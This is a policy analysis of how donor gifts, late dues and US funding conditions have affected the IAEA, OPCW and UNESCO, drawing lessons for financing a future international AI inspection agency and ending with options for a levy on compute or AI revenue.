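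Technology is harder for the IAEA to control because the agency does little research itself. Its members see it as a body that applies inspection methods and have preferred to develop new ones at home. The United States set up the first support programme for this purpose in 1977. In fiscal year 2022 it spent $103.4 million on domestic work that indirectly helped safeguards, more than three times the $30.7 million in cash and services it gave directly to the safeguards programme.

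American laboratories often start work on a device before the IAEA asks for it. They have developed seals that change colour when someone tampers with them, shielding for cameras' memory cards and a way to send surveillance images through reinforced concrete. If the IAEA likes a device, it can request further development. An agency that cannot pay for alternatives will mostly choose among tools its donors wanted to build, even if the tools themselves are unbiased. The problem could be worse for an AI agency if the only reliable tools for checking chips came from the companies that made them or the government that hosted most of them.

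Nuclear security is the clearest case of donors' priorities becoming the IAEA's. After the September 11 attacks, the agency's board created a Nuclear Security Fund to collect voluntary contributions for protecting nuclear material and facilities from thieves and saboteurs. The work is useful to almost everyone, but the governments most worried about nuclear terrorism could expand it without persuading other governments to pay. In 2026 the EU still considered this work "overly reliant" on extrabudgetary money.

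Gifts like these affect staffing as well as programmes. An office that does not know next year's income has good reason to hire people for one year at a time, and the IAEA has used one-year contracts for some of its nuclear security work. Staff on such contracts may leave just as they become useful. Their managers also have to keep donors interested, which takes time and probably favours projects that produce visible results before the next request for money. Donors' restrictions make planning harder still, because money reserved for one country or activity cannot cover a shortage elsewhere.

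Findlay concluded in 2016 that voluntary money and experts on loan helped fill gaps but distorted the IAEA's planning. He proposed moving nuclear security and other core work into the regular budget as part of a wider bargain over dues and technical aid. The EU's complaint ten years later suggests members have not made that bargain.

The IAEA also has to administer the gifts, and it charges donors an overhead, called programme support costs, to help pay for this. In a statement on the 2025 accounts, the EU (2026) noted a gap between the income from this charge and the spending it was supposed to cover, and asked the agency to bring the spending into line with the income. If the overhead is too low, members' dues subsidise projects that a donor chose.

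### Conditions set by American law

Congress attaches political conditions to some of the money. US law requires the government to withhold its share of the IAEA's technical aid to certain named countries, such as Cuba. If the United States supplied a quarter of the Technical Cooperation Fund and the fund spent $1 million on projects in Cuba, the United States would reduce its gift by $250,000. The fund could still pay for the Cuban projects with other countries' money, and the loss would fall on the whole fund. The law lets Congress say that no American money went to Cuba, but it does not necessarily reduce the aid Cuba receives.

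A second condition could do more to change the agency's behaviour. According to the Foundation for Middle East Peace's bill summary, *FY26 House NSRP (bill formerly known as SFOPS)*, the House repeated a "perennial stipulation" for one account that funds the IAEA. The agency loses this money if the Secretary of State finds that Israel has been shut out of agency activities it is entitled to join. The condition has a precedent, since the United States suspended its payments in 1982 after a dispute over Israel's participation.

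Other members know in advance what would trigger this condition, and it protects a member's right to participate rather than demanding a particular inspection result. But it can be triggered without a ruling by the IAEA's board or its lawyers that anyone has breached the statute. The largest donor decides for itself whether the agency has misbehaved and what the penalty will be, so the condition works as a financial check only when that donor judges fairly.

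### GAO's complaint and the State Department's response

GAO has pressed the IAEA to work out what its inspections cost. In 2013, GAO examined the state-level concept, the IAEA's new approach to planning inspections. The IAEA had previously planned them mainly around the type and quantity of a country's nuclear material and the kinds of facility that held it. The new approach also considers how that country could plausibly obtain a weapon, so the agency can concentrate on the most worrying routes. GAO found that the IAEA had not clearly defined how it would apply the concept and had not calculated the resources it would need.

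GAO closed its recommendations in August 2016, after deciding that the IAEA had defined the concept and that the State Department had identified where the agency needed American support to develop it. This was a practical response, but it partly substituted a list of things the United States could supply for an account of the agency's total needs. For an inspectorate that wants to depend less on gifts, a full cost estimate that all members could debate and put into the regular budget would have been more useful.

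An AI agency would face the same choice whenever it changed its inspection methods. If it never published the full cost of a new method, its members could keep dues low without admitting what they were leaving unfunded. Donors would then decide, one gift at a time, how much of the method the agency could use.

### Why gifts may not pay inspectors

The IAEA must pay its inspectors from the regular budget, which all members fund, and not from gifts, so a donor cannot end an inspector's job by declining to renew a grant. The rule also prevents a government from funding extra inspectors for a rival's facilities. This protection is valuable because inspectors have to make judgements on site that are hard for others to check later.

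But the rule covers inspectors, not everyone who contributes to a finding. In 2022 donors paid for 35 "cost-free experts" and 24 junior professionals. The experts are specialists whom governments fund to work at the agency for one to seven years, and the junior professionals usually stay for two. Their work included analysing countries' nuclear industries, training colleagues and evaluating data. A donor-funded analyst might therefore help decide whether an inspector's measurements were suspicious.

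Governments also help produce the technical evidence. Inspectors wipe surfaces at nuclear sites and send the samples to laboratories, which look for traces of undeclared material. Two Australian laboratories donate some of this analysis, and the United States provided $4.5 million worth in 2022. The American laboratories in the network include a US Air Force centre and several Department of Energy sites. Germany's support programme trains IAEA inspectors to inspect uranium enrichment plants.

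These arrangements do not necessarily bias results. The IAEA codes samples so that laboratories do not know which country they came from, and it can compare results from different laboratories. These precautions protect the evidence better than a rule about salaries could, because they would also catch honest mistakes. They are harder to apply to an expert who works at the agency's headquarters, knows which country is under review and expects to return to a government job.

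Under the salary rule, the number of inspectors depends on the regular budget, which members have frozen. Donors can pay for cameras, software and travel, but they cannot directly pay for the extra inspectors needed to use them. The agency can use gifts to cover other costs and free some of its regular budget for inspectors, but only if the regular budget was paying for something a donor is willing to fund.

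AI inspections would probably involve even more off-site work. Analysts might examine chip records, power use and logs of training runs, while a much smaller group visited data centres. If an AI agency copied the IAEA's rule word for word, the rule would cover the staff who visited sites, but donors could still pay most of the people who interpreted the evidence. A better version would cover anyone who chooses inspection sites, evaluates inspection data or drafts a finding.

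### Paying to verify the Iran deal

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is the best example of how this works when an inspectorate suddenly gets a large new job. Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, and the IAEA had to check that it did. The agency estimated the extra cost at about €9.2 million a year. Some commitments were due to last 15 years, so the total could have reached about €138 million.

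The governments that negotiated the deal gave the IAEA new work, but its regular budget had no money readily available for it. At first the agency relied on gifts. According to its reports to its board, it then moved part of the cost into the regular budget, and by 2018 it needed donors to cover about €4 million of that year's €9.2 million cost.

Gifts could pay for equipment in Iran straight away, but experienced inspectors had to come from elsewhere in the agency. GAO reported in 2016 that the IAEA planned to transfer 18 of them to its Iran office from other divisions while it recruited and trained more. The countries they had been covering may have received less attention for a while, although no donor had asked for that.

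The Iran money is a weak example of capture. Donors chose to fund one country's inspections, which would have looked like targeting if they had acted alone. But Iran had accepted the inspections, the UN Security Council had endorsed the deal, and the IAEA's board had authorised the agency to verify it. When the United States, the largest donor, left the deal in May 2018, the IAEA continued to verify it.

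An AI treaty would be most likely to face a funding gap in its first year or two. Governments could sign an agreement in the middle of a budget year and expect inspections within weeks, long before members had approved any dues to pay for them. Gifts are a reasonable way to cover the gap if they have an end date. Without one, members that had been getting free inspections would have little reason to start paying.

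### Have gifts changed what inspectors find?

The best-supported criticism of extrabudgetary funding is about its effect on priorities. Findlay complains that it distorts planning, and Carlson and Tilemann warn that gifts can give donors "disproportionate influence over the organisation's priorities and activities" and make the agency's work less neutral. To show that a donor bought a finding, which is a different charge, a critic would need to identify a conclusion that changed and connect the change to a particular gift.

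Accusations of bias against the IAEA are mostly about politics. Al Jazeera's *Rafael Grossi is eyeing the UN’s top job* (2026) reports that critics, especially Iran, have accused the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, of partisanship. *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (Najafi, 2026), which Iran's ambassador delivered at the September 2026 board meeting, set out reservations about Grossi's latest report and pointed to a US-sponsored measure the board had adopted in June. The board consists of 35 governments, so its votes reflect their politics and do not show that the agency's staff changed their evidence.

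Grossi was also a candidate for UN Secretary-General, on a reform agenda that Al Jazeera describes as favourable to President Donald Trump. The United States can veto any candidate for that post. If the head of an inspectorate did try to please Washington, a candidacy like this would be a more direct motive than a grant for laboratory equipment, and restrictions on gifts would not remove it.

The EU (2026) defended the IAEA's work on Iran as "professional, independent and impartial", but EU members also donate to the agency. Grossi told the board in June 2026 that there were "no double or triple standards" at the IAEA (IAEA, 2026). He was speaking about attacks on nuclear facilities, so his statement does not answer a charge that money influenced an inspection.

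Grossi's findings on Iran offer a better test because other people can check their basis. He reported that inspectors had not had access to the sites attacked in June 2025 for almost a year and could not verify 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. They had stopped all inspections in Iran in February 2026 because of the war and had resumed only a routine one, at the Bushehr power plant. Iran could dispute what the board should do about the missing information, but it was missing because of war and lack of access, and would be missing regardless of who paid for the agency's cameras.

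None of these accusations includes an example of a safeguards finding that changed because of a gift. This is only limited reassurance, because a decision to look less closely at a donor would leave no altered report, and the IAEA keeps many details of its inspections confidential. Outsiders can more easily see which tasks donors accepted than which questions an analyst decided not to pursue.

The IAEA's experience also may not carry over to an AI agency. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspections of all their nuclear material, but exempts the five recognised nuclear-weapon states from this requirement. One of them, the United States, is the IAEA's largest donor, so it has relatively little to gain from lenient inspections at home. Its main interest is in thorough inspections of other countries, which the agency's mandate usually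 requires anyway.

The United States accepts some inspections voluntarily, and in 2022 it gave the IAEA $750,000 for safeguards at Department of Energy sites. An inspected party was paying its inspector, but the gift was less than half of one per cent of the safeguards budget. In an AI agency, the United States could be both the largest donor and the host of most of the computing power under inspection. The same kind of gift would then pay for a large part of the agency's central task, and the donor would care much more about the result.

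Countries such as Japan, Germany and South Korea would make a closer comparison, because they support safeguards and also have large nuclear industries that the IAEA inspects. A study could compare how the agency treated unexplained results in these countries and in countries that give little, adjusting for industry size and past behaviour. This would be difficult because the records are confidential, but an AI agency could prepare for a similar study of its own work by recording every anomaly, who reviewed it and who paid the reviewer.

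### The dues crisis

The IAEA's most urgent recent problem has been late dues, which gifts can do little to fix. The agency can spend earmarked gifts only on their stated purpose, and the salary rule bars it from using them to pay inspectors. It could therefore have money for new surveillance equipment and still be unable to pay the people who install and check it.

The IAEA has warned before that it was about to run out of money. In September 2023, Grossi told the board that he did not know whether he could pay salaries in a month's time, as World Nuclear News reported in *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns*. The agency kept operating, which is a reason to read each new warning carefully, but the figures have worsened since then.

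In November 2025, according to the EU (2025), Grossi described a "serious liquidity situation" caused by late payments. All EU members had paid in full. The agency's accounts for 2025 show €124.2 million in unpaid regular-budget dues, a total the EU called unprecedented. That was nearly a third of the year's dues, although the total may include older debts. The auditor, India's Comptroller and Auditor General, approved the accounts without reservation, so the problem was members' payments rather than the bookkeeping.

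The shortage had not yet forced the agency to abandon much of its programme. It used 99.8 per cent of its regular budget in 2025, slightly more than in 2024. That suggests it was using up its cash to keep working, which it could not do indefinitely.

In June 2026 the IAEA had only enough cash to last until mid-August, and its managers had already looked for savings, including in staff benefits, according to the EU (2026). Carlson and Tilemann report that Grossi warned the agency would not be able to meet its legal obligations without significant payments. The UN, which has a separate budget, expected to run short at about the same time.

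The IAEA's members agreed to discuss a larger working capital fund. Its staff proposed raising the fund to one-twelfth of the regular budget, or one month's spending, which would be about €37 million under the proposed 2026 budget. The EU supported the idea, but members planned to settle the details only in 2027.

A one-month reserve would help with ordinary late payments, but not with a long delay by the largest payers. If the United States and China paid nothing and every other member paid on 1 January, the remaining 55 per cent of the dues would last until about 20 July, and the full reserve would keep the IAEA running until about 19 August. The unpaid dues in the 2025 accounts equalled more than three months of spending, so the IAEA would need a reserve at least three times as large as the one its staff proposed to cover a gap of that size.

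The IAEA has the same two-year voting penalty as the UN. Carlson and Tilemann think this penalty has been enough to prevent long defaults, but a country can pay nine months late every year without coming close to the limit. The agency postpones work because its two largest contributors do not pay on time, even though Japan, South Korea and Australia do.

No clear public demand is attached to these delays, so it would be wrong to treat all of them as withholding. In September 2025 the United States seemed willing to favour the IAEA over other bodies. According to the State Department's *Congressional Notification Transmittal Letter* (2025), the United States had paid the agency $83.4 million that year and planned to pay the remaining $33.3 million, but planned to pay none of the $269.6 million it still owed to the UN's regular budget.

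That preference gave the IAEA some protection, but it also made its income depend on Washington's opinion of its work. A director who knows that the largest contributor is ranking agencies has a reason to stay near the top of the list. The letter does not show that the IAEA changed anything to earn its rank, and the United States has its own reasons to value nuclear inspections.

The IAEA stayed open through August 2026. Its board met in September and inspections continued, so either enough money arrived or the agency put off other bills. Carlson and Tilemann were still describing a financial crisis that month. In October, Stricker (2026) wrote in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* that two leading nonproliferation agencies, presumably including the IAEA, faced American funding limits even though the State Department had described both as directly advancing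 US national security.

Deutsch (2026) reports in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that by November the world's chemical weapons inspectorate was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget, largely because of unpaid American dues, and might have to pause the destruction of banned munitions in Syria. Fourteen months earlier, the State Department had planned to pay the agency everything the United States still owed, as it had for the IAEA.

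## Has financial pressure changed what agencies decide or who leads them?

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which was missing a quarter of its budget in November 2026, had already come under American financial pressure in 2002, when its members dismissed its director-general at the request of the United States, its largest contributor. This is probably the best documented case of financial pressure contributing to the removal of an inspectorate's head. The United States has also cut off funding to the IAEA and UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, after votes about Israel and Palestine.

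| Case | American demand | Financial pressure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA, 1982 | Full participation for Israel | Suspended payments | The agency confirmed Israel's membership and payments resumed |
| OPCW, 2002 | Removal of the director-general | An implied threat to keep back about €6 million | Members dismissed him, and a tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful |
| UNESCO, from 2011 | No full membership for Palestine | All American dues until the country left in 2018 | Palestine stayed a member |
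| OPCW, 2026 | None made public | About $17 million unpaid in September | A pause in operations and no visible concession |

### The removal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, had led the OPCW since 1997. In May 2000 its members, including the United States, extended his term to 2005 by acclamation. The United States turned against him within two years. American officials and four allied governments first approached Brazil privately to arrange his departure, as Brugger (2002) reported in *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative*.

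When that failed, the United States asked the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council to pass a motion of no confidence in Bustani. The motion needed 28 votes, a two-thirds majority, and got 17. Washington then asked for a special session of all the members, which met in April 2002. Decisions there needed only two-thirds of the votes cast for or against. The session dismissed Bustani by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions, according to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal in *Judgment No. 2232* (2003).

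The voting rule mattered a great deal, because the council's rule would have required 97 of the OPCW's 145 members to vote for his removal. Under the rule that applied, he would have stayed in office if 18 of the 43 governments that abstained had voted no.

The United States paid 22 per cent of the OPCW's budget. Brugger cites an OPCW official who described implicit American threats not to pay the rest of that year's dues if Bustani stayed. On the eve of the vote, in the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session* (2002), Bustani put the American contribution at €12 million, of which €6 million had already arrived, and asked, "Is the OPCW's independence this cheap?" On those figures, the other members could have covered the remaining €6 million by raising their dues by about 14 per cent for one year.

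Nobody knows how many votes the threat changed. Many of the 48 governments were American allies that may simply have agreed with the complaints. Observers speculated at the time that others feared for the agency's income. Some members reportedly paid their arrears in the days or hours before the session, which allowed them to take part, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Diplomatic Offensive Removes OPCW Director-General* (2002). Brazilian newspapers alleged that Washington had agreed to pay some members' dues in return for support, but a State Department official denied it.

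After the vote, an American official indicated that the United States would speed up payment of what it owed. One would expect this if the United States had used the money as a threat, but a government that had sincerely lost confidence in the agency's management might also have paid more readily once the management changed.

The pressure would count as a financial check only if Bustani had breached the OPCW's mandate. In its published case, the United States made accusations of this kind, alleging that he had threatened punitive inspections of industrial sites in five countries that had complained to him, and that he had offered inspectors for work in Iraq over members' objections. The first, if true, was a serious abuse of an inspectorate's power.

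Bustani told the special session that his real offence was insisting that inspectors get the same access in every country. He also said that an unnamed member had once tried to make him hand over a copy of every inspection report. An independent inquiry could have tested both accounts. Bustani had offered to submit to one, and said his critics had refused because it would have cleared him.

Much of the American case concerned money. The OPCW was carrying out only 55 per cent of its planned inspections that year, which the State Department blamed on Bustani's financial management. Bustani blamed three years of budgets too small for the work members had ordered. Douglas Scott, president of a Canadian disarmament group, attributed about a quarter of the roughly 30 complaints in an American paper to an inadequate budget, for which he held the United States largely responsible. Donald Mahley,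 the American representative, conceded that Bustani was not solely responsible for the financial difficulties, according to the Acronym Institute's *Statements to CWC Special Session, April 21*.

Anyone designing an AI agency should worry that a large contributor can help keep an inspectorate short of money, wait until inspections fall behind, and then cite the backlog as a reason to replace the director. The OPCW's backlog probably had more than one cause. Trevor Findlay, who later wrote the IAEA budget study discussed above, called the American campaign "ham fisted" but thought that the OPCW's management and transparency needed a lot of improvement.

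The pressure had also begun to affect another appointment before the vote. On 5 April, Bustani wrote to members' foreign ministers that no director should depend on the whims of a few major contributors. On the same day, according to Mahley, he tried to save his job by privately offering to let the United States choose an American as his deputy if it dropped the special session. The United States refused and read the offer aloud to the members.

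Bustani appealed to the tribunal, which hears employment disputes at many international agencies. The OPCW argued that the dismissal was a political decision outside the tribunal's reach. The judges disagreed, ruling that ending an official's contract early is an administrative act even when the reasons are political. They found the stated reasons "extremely vague" and ruled that members could not remove the head of an agency at will. They said dismissal might be justified for grave misconduct, but only after a fair procedure before an independent and impartial body.

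The Administrative Tribunal set Bustani's dismissal aside in July 2003. He had not asked for his job back. He received his salary up to May 2005, less any sums already paid on his departure, plus €50,000 for moral injury and €5,000 in costs. He had asked for €1 million for the injury, which he intended to return to the OPCW for technical assistance to developing countries. The tribunal did not rule on his claim that the United States had threatened to withhold its dues, because it had already found the dismissal unlawful on other grounds.

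The OPCW had to pay the compensation, so the government that had campaigned for the dismissal faced no special penalty. By then a new director had been in office for a year. The case is closer to capture than to a check on the agency, since no one established a breach and the treaty contained no procedure for removing a director. But the evidence supports a narrower claim than Bustani's. It shows that a government that paid a fifth of the budget could remove an agency's head with the help of 47 others, and that it probably used money as one of its tools.

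### The IAEA and Israel's credentials

Israel bombed a research reactor in Iraq in June 1981. That autumn Iraq led an attempt to suspend Israel from the IAEA. Weeks of lobbying by the United States and other Western governments prevented the suspension, according to *Israel Escapes IAEA Suspension This Year* (1981), a declassified American analysis. But members stopped technical assistance to Israel and postponed the larger question for a year.

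In September 1982 the agency's annual conference rejected a proposal to suspend Israel, which required a two-thirds majority. Iraq then asked the conference to reject the credentials of Israel's delegation, the papers that confirm who represents a country. This required only a simple majority. Before the vote, the American delegate warned that the United States would walk out and reconsider its participation in the agency's work if Iraq's proposal passed.

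The proposal failed on a 40–40 tie. The delegate of Madagascar then said he had been in the room and wished to vote yes. The agency's legal director advised that the late vote should count, and the conference president agreed. An American appeal against his ruling failed by 37 votes to 40. The conference then adopted the amended resolution by 41 votes to 39, according to the IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Forty-Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1983). The American, British and Italian delegations left the hall.

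The exclusion had almost no practical effect on Israel because it came on the last afternoon of the conference. Even so, by November the United States had curtailed its presence at the IAEA and suspended its payments while it reassessed its membership. Hans Blix, the agency's head, gave this account to the UN General Assembly's *71st Plenary Meeting* (1982). He called renewed American participation vitally important and asked governments to agree on a common rule for credentials so that technical agencies could avoid such disputes.

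The United States returned in early 1983, after the IAEA confirmed that Israel remained a full member. At that year's conference, according to the IAEA record of the debate, the United States warned again that its delegation would leave and its participation would stop if members rejected Israel's credentials. Israel has kept its membership ever since.

Of the four cases, this one can most plausibly be called a financial check. The United States could argue that the majority had got around a specific rule, the two-thirds requirement for suspension. Several other governments shared at least part of the objection. France, for example, complained only about counting a vote after the president had announced the result. But the agency's lawyer and its conference had ruled against the American reading, and the United States alone chose the penalty and decided when to lift it.

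The concession also required little of the IAEA, which only had to confirm that Israel was still a member, since the vote had never ended its membership. Members did not have to admit that the vote was wrong or change any inspection. The episode is therefore good evidence that a large payer can deter a particular kind of vote, but weak evidence about how it could affect technical findings.

### UNESCO and Palestine

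Laws that Congress passed in 1990 and 1994 bar American money for any UN agency that gives Palestine the same standing as a member state. UNESCO's members knew this when they admitted Palestine on 31 October 2011, by 107 votes to 14 with 52 abstentions. The United States, which paid 22 per cent of UNESCO's dues, stopped paying at once.

UNESCO froze hiring, cut programmes and appealed for emergency donations, but its members did not reconsider Palestine's admission. The United States lost its vote in UNESCO's general conference in November 2013 because of its arrears, and left the agency at the end of 2018 owing more than $600 million. Congress later allowed a waiver, and the Biden administration rejoined in July 2023 and began to pay off the debt, with Palestine still a member. In July 2025 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave again at the end of December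 2026.

The automatic penalty made the threat believable, but it also meant that American diplomats could not offer to restore part of the money in return for a smaller concession, such as a delay or a different form of membership, unless Congress changed the law. UNESCO's rules let a two-thirds majority admit a state, so Palestine's admission was lawful, and the attempt to control that decision by cutting off funds failed.

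It also made UNESCO less dependent on the United States. When the United States announced the second withdrawal, Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's head, said American money had fallen to 8 per cent of the agency's total budget. An agency that survives a long cut-off is less vulnerable to the next one. UNESCO could shrink and find other donors because much of its work is projects that can be delayed. An inspectorate has fewer such options, since a country can use the months without inspections to hide what it is doing.

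The laws may have had more effect on other UN agencies. Any that considered admitting Palestine knew from UNESCO's experience that they would lose their American dues. This may have kept some applications from reaching a vote, but there is little evidence of applications that were never made.

The IAEA and UNESCO cases probably turned out differently because UNESCO's members would have had to give up more. At the IAEA, a statement about Israel's status was enough. UNESCO's members would have had to expel a state that 107 of them had just voted to admit, in front of their own publics. The amount of money mattered less, since the United States paid as large a share of UNESCO's dues as it did of the OPCW's in 2002, when the OPCW's members gave way.

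### The OPCW's missing quarter

The OPCW's shortage in 2026 involved more money than the threat against Bustani, but no public demand accompanied it. In September the United States still owed the agency $17 million for the year, roughly a fifth of a $90 million budget that it had voted for. Gregory Koblentz, a specialist in chemical and biological weapons, gave these figures in a letter co-signed by 18 other experts, which Erath (2026) reprinted in *Time To Fund the OPCW*. By October the United States had paid about 20 per cent of its 2026 dues, according to a Washington Post report summarised by the Russian agency ПРАЙМ in *США выплатили 20% от положенных взносов в ОЗХО, пишет WP* (2026).

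A quarter of the budget is about $23 million. If the American debt was still near $17 million in November, it made up about three-quarters of the gap, and other late payers owed the rest.

The OPCW's financial advisers warned in July that it might have to cancel or postpone inspections from mid-August. In November the new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that the agency would pause operational activities in December to take stock, Deutsch reports. Its inspectors had confirmed the discovery of dozens of chemical weapons in Syria in May, left over from Bashar al-Assad's government, and had supervised the destruction of just over half of them by late September. A pause would delay the destruction of the rest.

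Erath thinks this was not withholding. He writes that the OPCW has long had support from both American parties and "appears to have been caught in general skepticism about international organizations". Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, likewise describes a halt in funding that endangers work the United States has long supported. Neither identifies anything Washington wanted the agency to do. The United States was also behind on its dues to the UN and the IAEA that year, which fits a general unwillingness to pay better than a dispute with the OPCW alone.

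Washington may have made a demand in private. The threat in 2002 was only implicit, and outsiders learned of it from an unnamed official and from Bustani. But without evidence of a demand, this is best described as non-payment, not as a check or capture. The non-payment still gives Dallafior a reason to avoid offending Washington, just as late payments give the heads of the UN and the IAEA one.

The two OPCW episodes also show that the size of an unpaid bill is a poor guide to its political effect. In 2002 a threat to withhold €6 million came with one clear request that members could grant quickly. The debt in 2026 was larger but came with no request, so members had no concession to offer and could only cut operations.

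### What researchers have measured

Public disputes are a biased sample of financial pressure, because a director who gives way early never faces a vote. Statistical studies can in principle detect less visible effects across many projects or agencies. Most examine earmarked development aid, because donors publish a lot of data about it.

The largest of these studies compares 7,571 projects that five development lenders approved between 1990 and 2020. In *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations*, Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg (2023) ask what donors lose when they earmark. They argue that a donor uses an agency for its expertise but also wants control over the money, and that the reports and extra evaluations needed for control take up the experts' time.

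At the World Bank, internal evaluators rated the staff's work on each project from 1 to 6. After adjusting for country, sector and year of approval, the researchers found that projects with earmarked money scored slightly lower than projects paid for from core funds, by 0.06 points. The effect on cost was much larger. In data on about 3,000 projects, those with earmarked money cost around 1.5 times as much to supervise.

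Donors might earmark money for favourite projects that would have gone badly anyway. To reduce this problem, the researchers relied on donors' preference for some types of World Bank loan over others. They predicted whether a project would have earmarked money from how common earmarking was among loans of the same type that year, then compared projects using those predictions. Earmarked projects still did worse. The method assumes that loan types do not differ in other ways that affect staff performance. The researchers tried to correct for any such differences by controlling for the average performance of other loans of the same type.

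Although the researchers studied 7,571 projects, the loss in performance was statistically significant only at the World Bank and the African Development Bank. The Caribbean Development Bank contributed just 14 projects, and the estimate for the International Fund for Agricultural Development was in the opposite direction. The researchers found the effect when they looked at how well the Bank's staff had done their jobs, but not when they looked at whether projects achieved their goals. The evidence that supervision cost more is stronger.

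Earmarks may also change who works for an agency. In *How Financial Resources Affect the Autonomy of International Public Administrations*, Ege and Bauer (2017) analysed financial and staffing data from 15 UN agencies over time. More voluntary money was associated with more staff, but agencies that got a larger share of their income from voluntary money reduced the proportion of permanent staff in the following years.

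Ege and Bauer's finding fits the short contracts in the IAEA's nuclear security work. An official whose contract depends on next year's donation has more to lose from annoying a donor than one with a permanent post. But Ege and Bauer measured employment, not decisions, so their result supports only the first step in an argument about capture, that donor money makes staff's jobs less secure. They did not test whether staff with insecure jobs then reach conclusions donors prefer.

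A 2017 study by Ranjit Lall found that agencies with more autonomy in practice tended to perform better, according to *Does earmarked funding affect the performance of international organisations?* (Reinsberg and Siauwijaya, 2024). Lall judged autonomy by an agency's expertise and its alliances with groups outside government. The cause could run in both directions, because good work also attracts experts and allies.

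Erin Graham, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, explains in *How Funding Sidelined Multilateralism at the United Nations* (2024) that the members' governing bodies do not directly control earmarked money. Developing countries keep their equal votes, but those votes cover a shrinking share of the spending. In *Money and multilateralism*, Graham calls the result an "increasingly bilateral United Nations", meaning that much of its work now follows arrangements between a UN agency and a single donor.

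In *The institutional design of funding rules at international organizations*, Graham dates the change to the 1960s, earlier than most accounts, which begin with the growth of earmarks around 1990. The UN's first voluntary aid programmes prohibited earmarks. Members began to relax the rule when governments such as the Netherlands and Sweden, which wanted the UN to do more, offered extra money for particular purposes. Graham argues that such supporters, rather than governments that wanted to restrain the UN, had the strongest reasons to allow earmarks. Decades later, other donors used the same rules to replace unrestricted money and limit what the UN could do.

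This historical evidence comes from one family of institutions, so it cannot provide an effect size. It is still the most useful of these studies for the founders of an AI agency, who might accept a friendly government's earmarked gift in the first year without expecting to depend on such gifts later. Reliance on earmarked money is hard to reverse. In 2018 UN members signed a Funding Compact that called for a larger share of unrestricted money, but by 2024 the unrestricted share of voluntary funding had fallen.

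### Why aid projects are a poor guide to inspections

Most newer research is still about aid. The University of Glasgow's *Resourcing International Organisations*, a £1.4 million research programme, ran from 2022 to 2025. Its publications cover World Bank spending, UN development projects, food and agriculture agencies, and recipient countries' control over aid, but none deals with weapons inspectors.

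Estimates from aid may understate the risk for an AI agency, because a funder whose own data centres are under inspection has much more at stake than an aid donor. A donor usually pays for work in another country. It may have political favourites there, but it does not normally receive the project or face a penalty if evaluators rate it poorly.

The measures used for aid projects also suit inspections poorly. World Bank evaluators can assess whether staff designed and supervised a project competently. An inspectorate could do well on a similar test by completing every planned visit on time and within budget, even if its managers had left the largest payer's most sensitive laboratory off the plan. Detecting that omission would require confidential records of how sites were selected, and aid databases contain nothing comparable.

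There are also too few inspectorates to study with the same statistical methods. Heinzel and colleagues had data on thousands of projects, and Ege and Bauer had many years of staffing records for 15 agencies. The IAEA and the OPCW have had about eleven permanent heads between them, and members have dismissed one, Bustani. No regression could separate the effect of money on his dismissal from the effects of his management, the coming war in Iraq and the wider influence of the United States.

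## How would a levy on compute or AI revenue work, and what would it raise?

The IAEA and the OPCW ran short of money in 2026 because a few governments paid late or not at all. A levy would charge the AI industry instead, which is now so large that 0.1 per cent of one company's sales could fund an agency the size of the IAEA. The harder tasks are finding something to levy that companies cannot easily hide, and getting the money to the agency without sending it through the same governments.

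### Five possible bases

The choice between a levy on compute and one on AI revenue depends partly on what inspectors would already count. An agency that tracks chips would collect some of the data for a chip levy in its normal work, but it would need a separate staff of auditors to tax chatbot sales.

| Base | Who would measure it | Who would pay first | Main ways to avoid it | Would inspections produce the data? |
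|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips sold | Financial auditors and customs officers | Chipmakers or importers | Buying from makers outside the treaty | Numbers of chips, but not prices |
| Computing capacity installed | The agency | Data centre owners | Hiding clusters or keeping them below the threshold | Yes |
| Computation used in training | Developers and cloud companies | Developers | Under-reporting, or training in non-member countries | Yes, for large runs |
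| Tokens served | Cloud companies | AI companies | Miscounting, or running models on private hardware | No |
| AI revenue | Tax authorities | AI companies | Bundling AI with other products, or moving sales to affiliates | No |

Chip sales are probably the easiest of these to audit, because a few companies sell most advanced AI chips and publish accounts. A levy on the first sale would cover chips later smuggled abroad, since the maker would already have paid. It would miss chips that companies such as Google design for their own data centres, unless the treaty assigned them a price. The bigger weakness is that the maker pays only once per chip. Under an agreement like MIRI's, which would halt the development of the most advanced AI, sales would probably collapse just as inspectors began the expensive work of finding the chips already in use.

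A yearly charge on installed capacity would avoid that problem, because owners would pay for as long as they kept the chips. But it would give the agency a financial interest in its own findings. Discovering a hidden cluster would increase the agency's income, whereas under dues based on computing power it would only change how members divide a fixed budget. Members could remove this incentive by setting the budget first and dividing it by total capacity to get each year's rate, though the agency's income would then no longer grow automatically with the industry.

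Regulators already use training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs, the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs), as a rough guide to how capable and risky a model is. An agency that monitored large training runs would have the figures needed to calculate a levy on computation. However, the Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* points out that the tax base shrinks as training becomes more efficient. If engineers learned to train the same model with half the computation, the levy would fall by half, although the model would be just as dangerous and no cheaper to inspect.

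In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) accept that FLOPs may be easier to audit but prefer to tax tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. An AI company would pay a percentage of what it bills for tokens. The cloud company that runs the model would check the token count without seeing how the model works. If that failed, it would apply a standard rate based on average use of similar models. As a last resort, auditors would examine how the model had generated its output.

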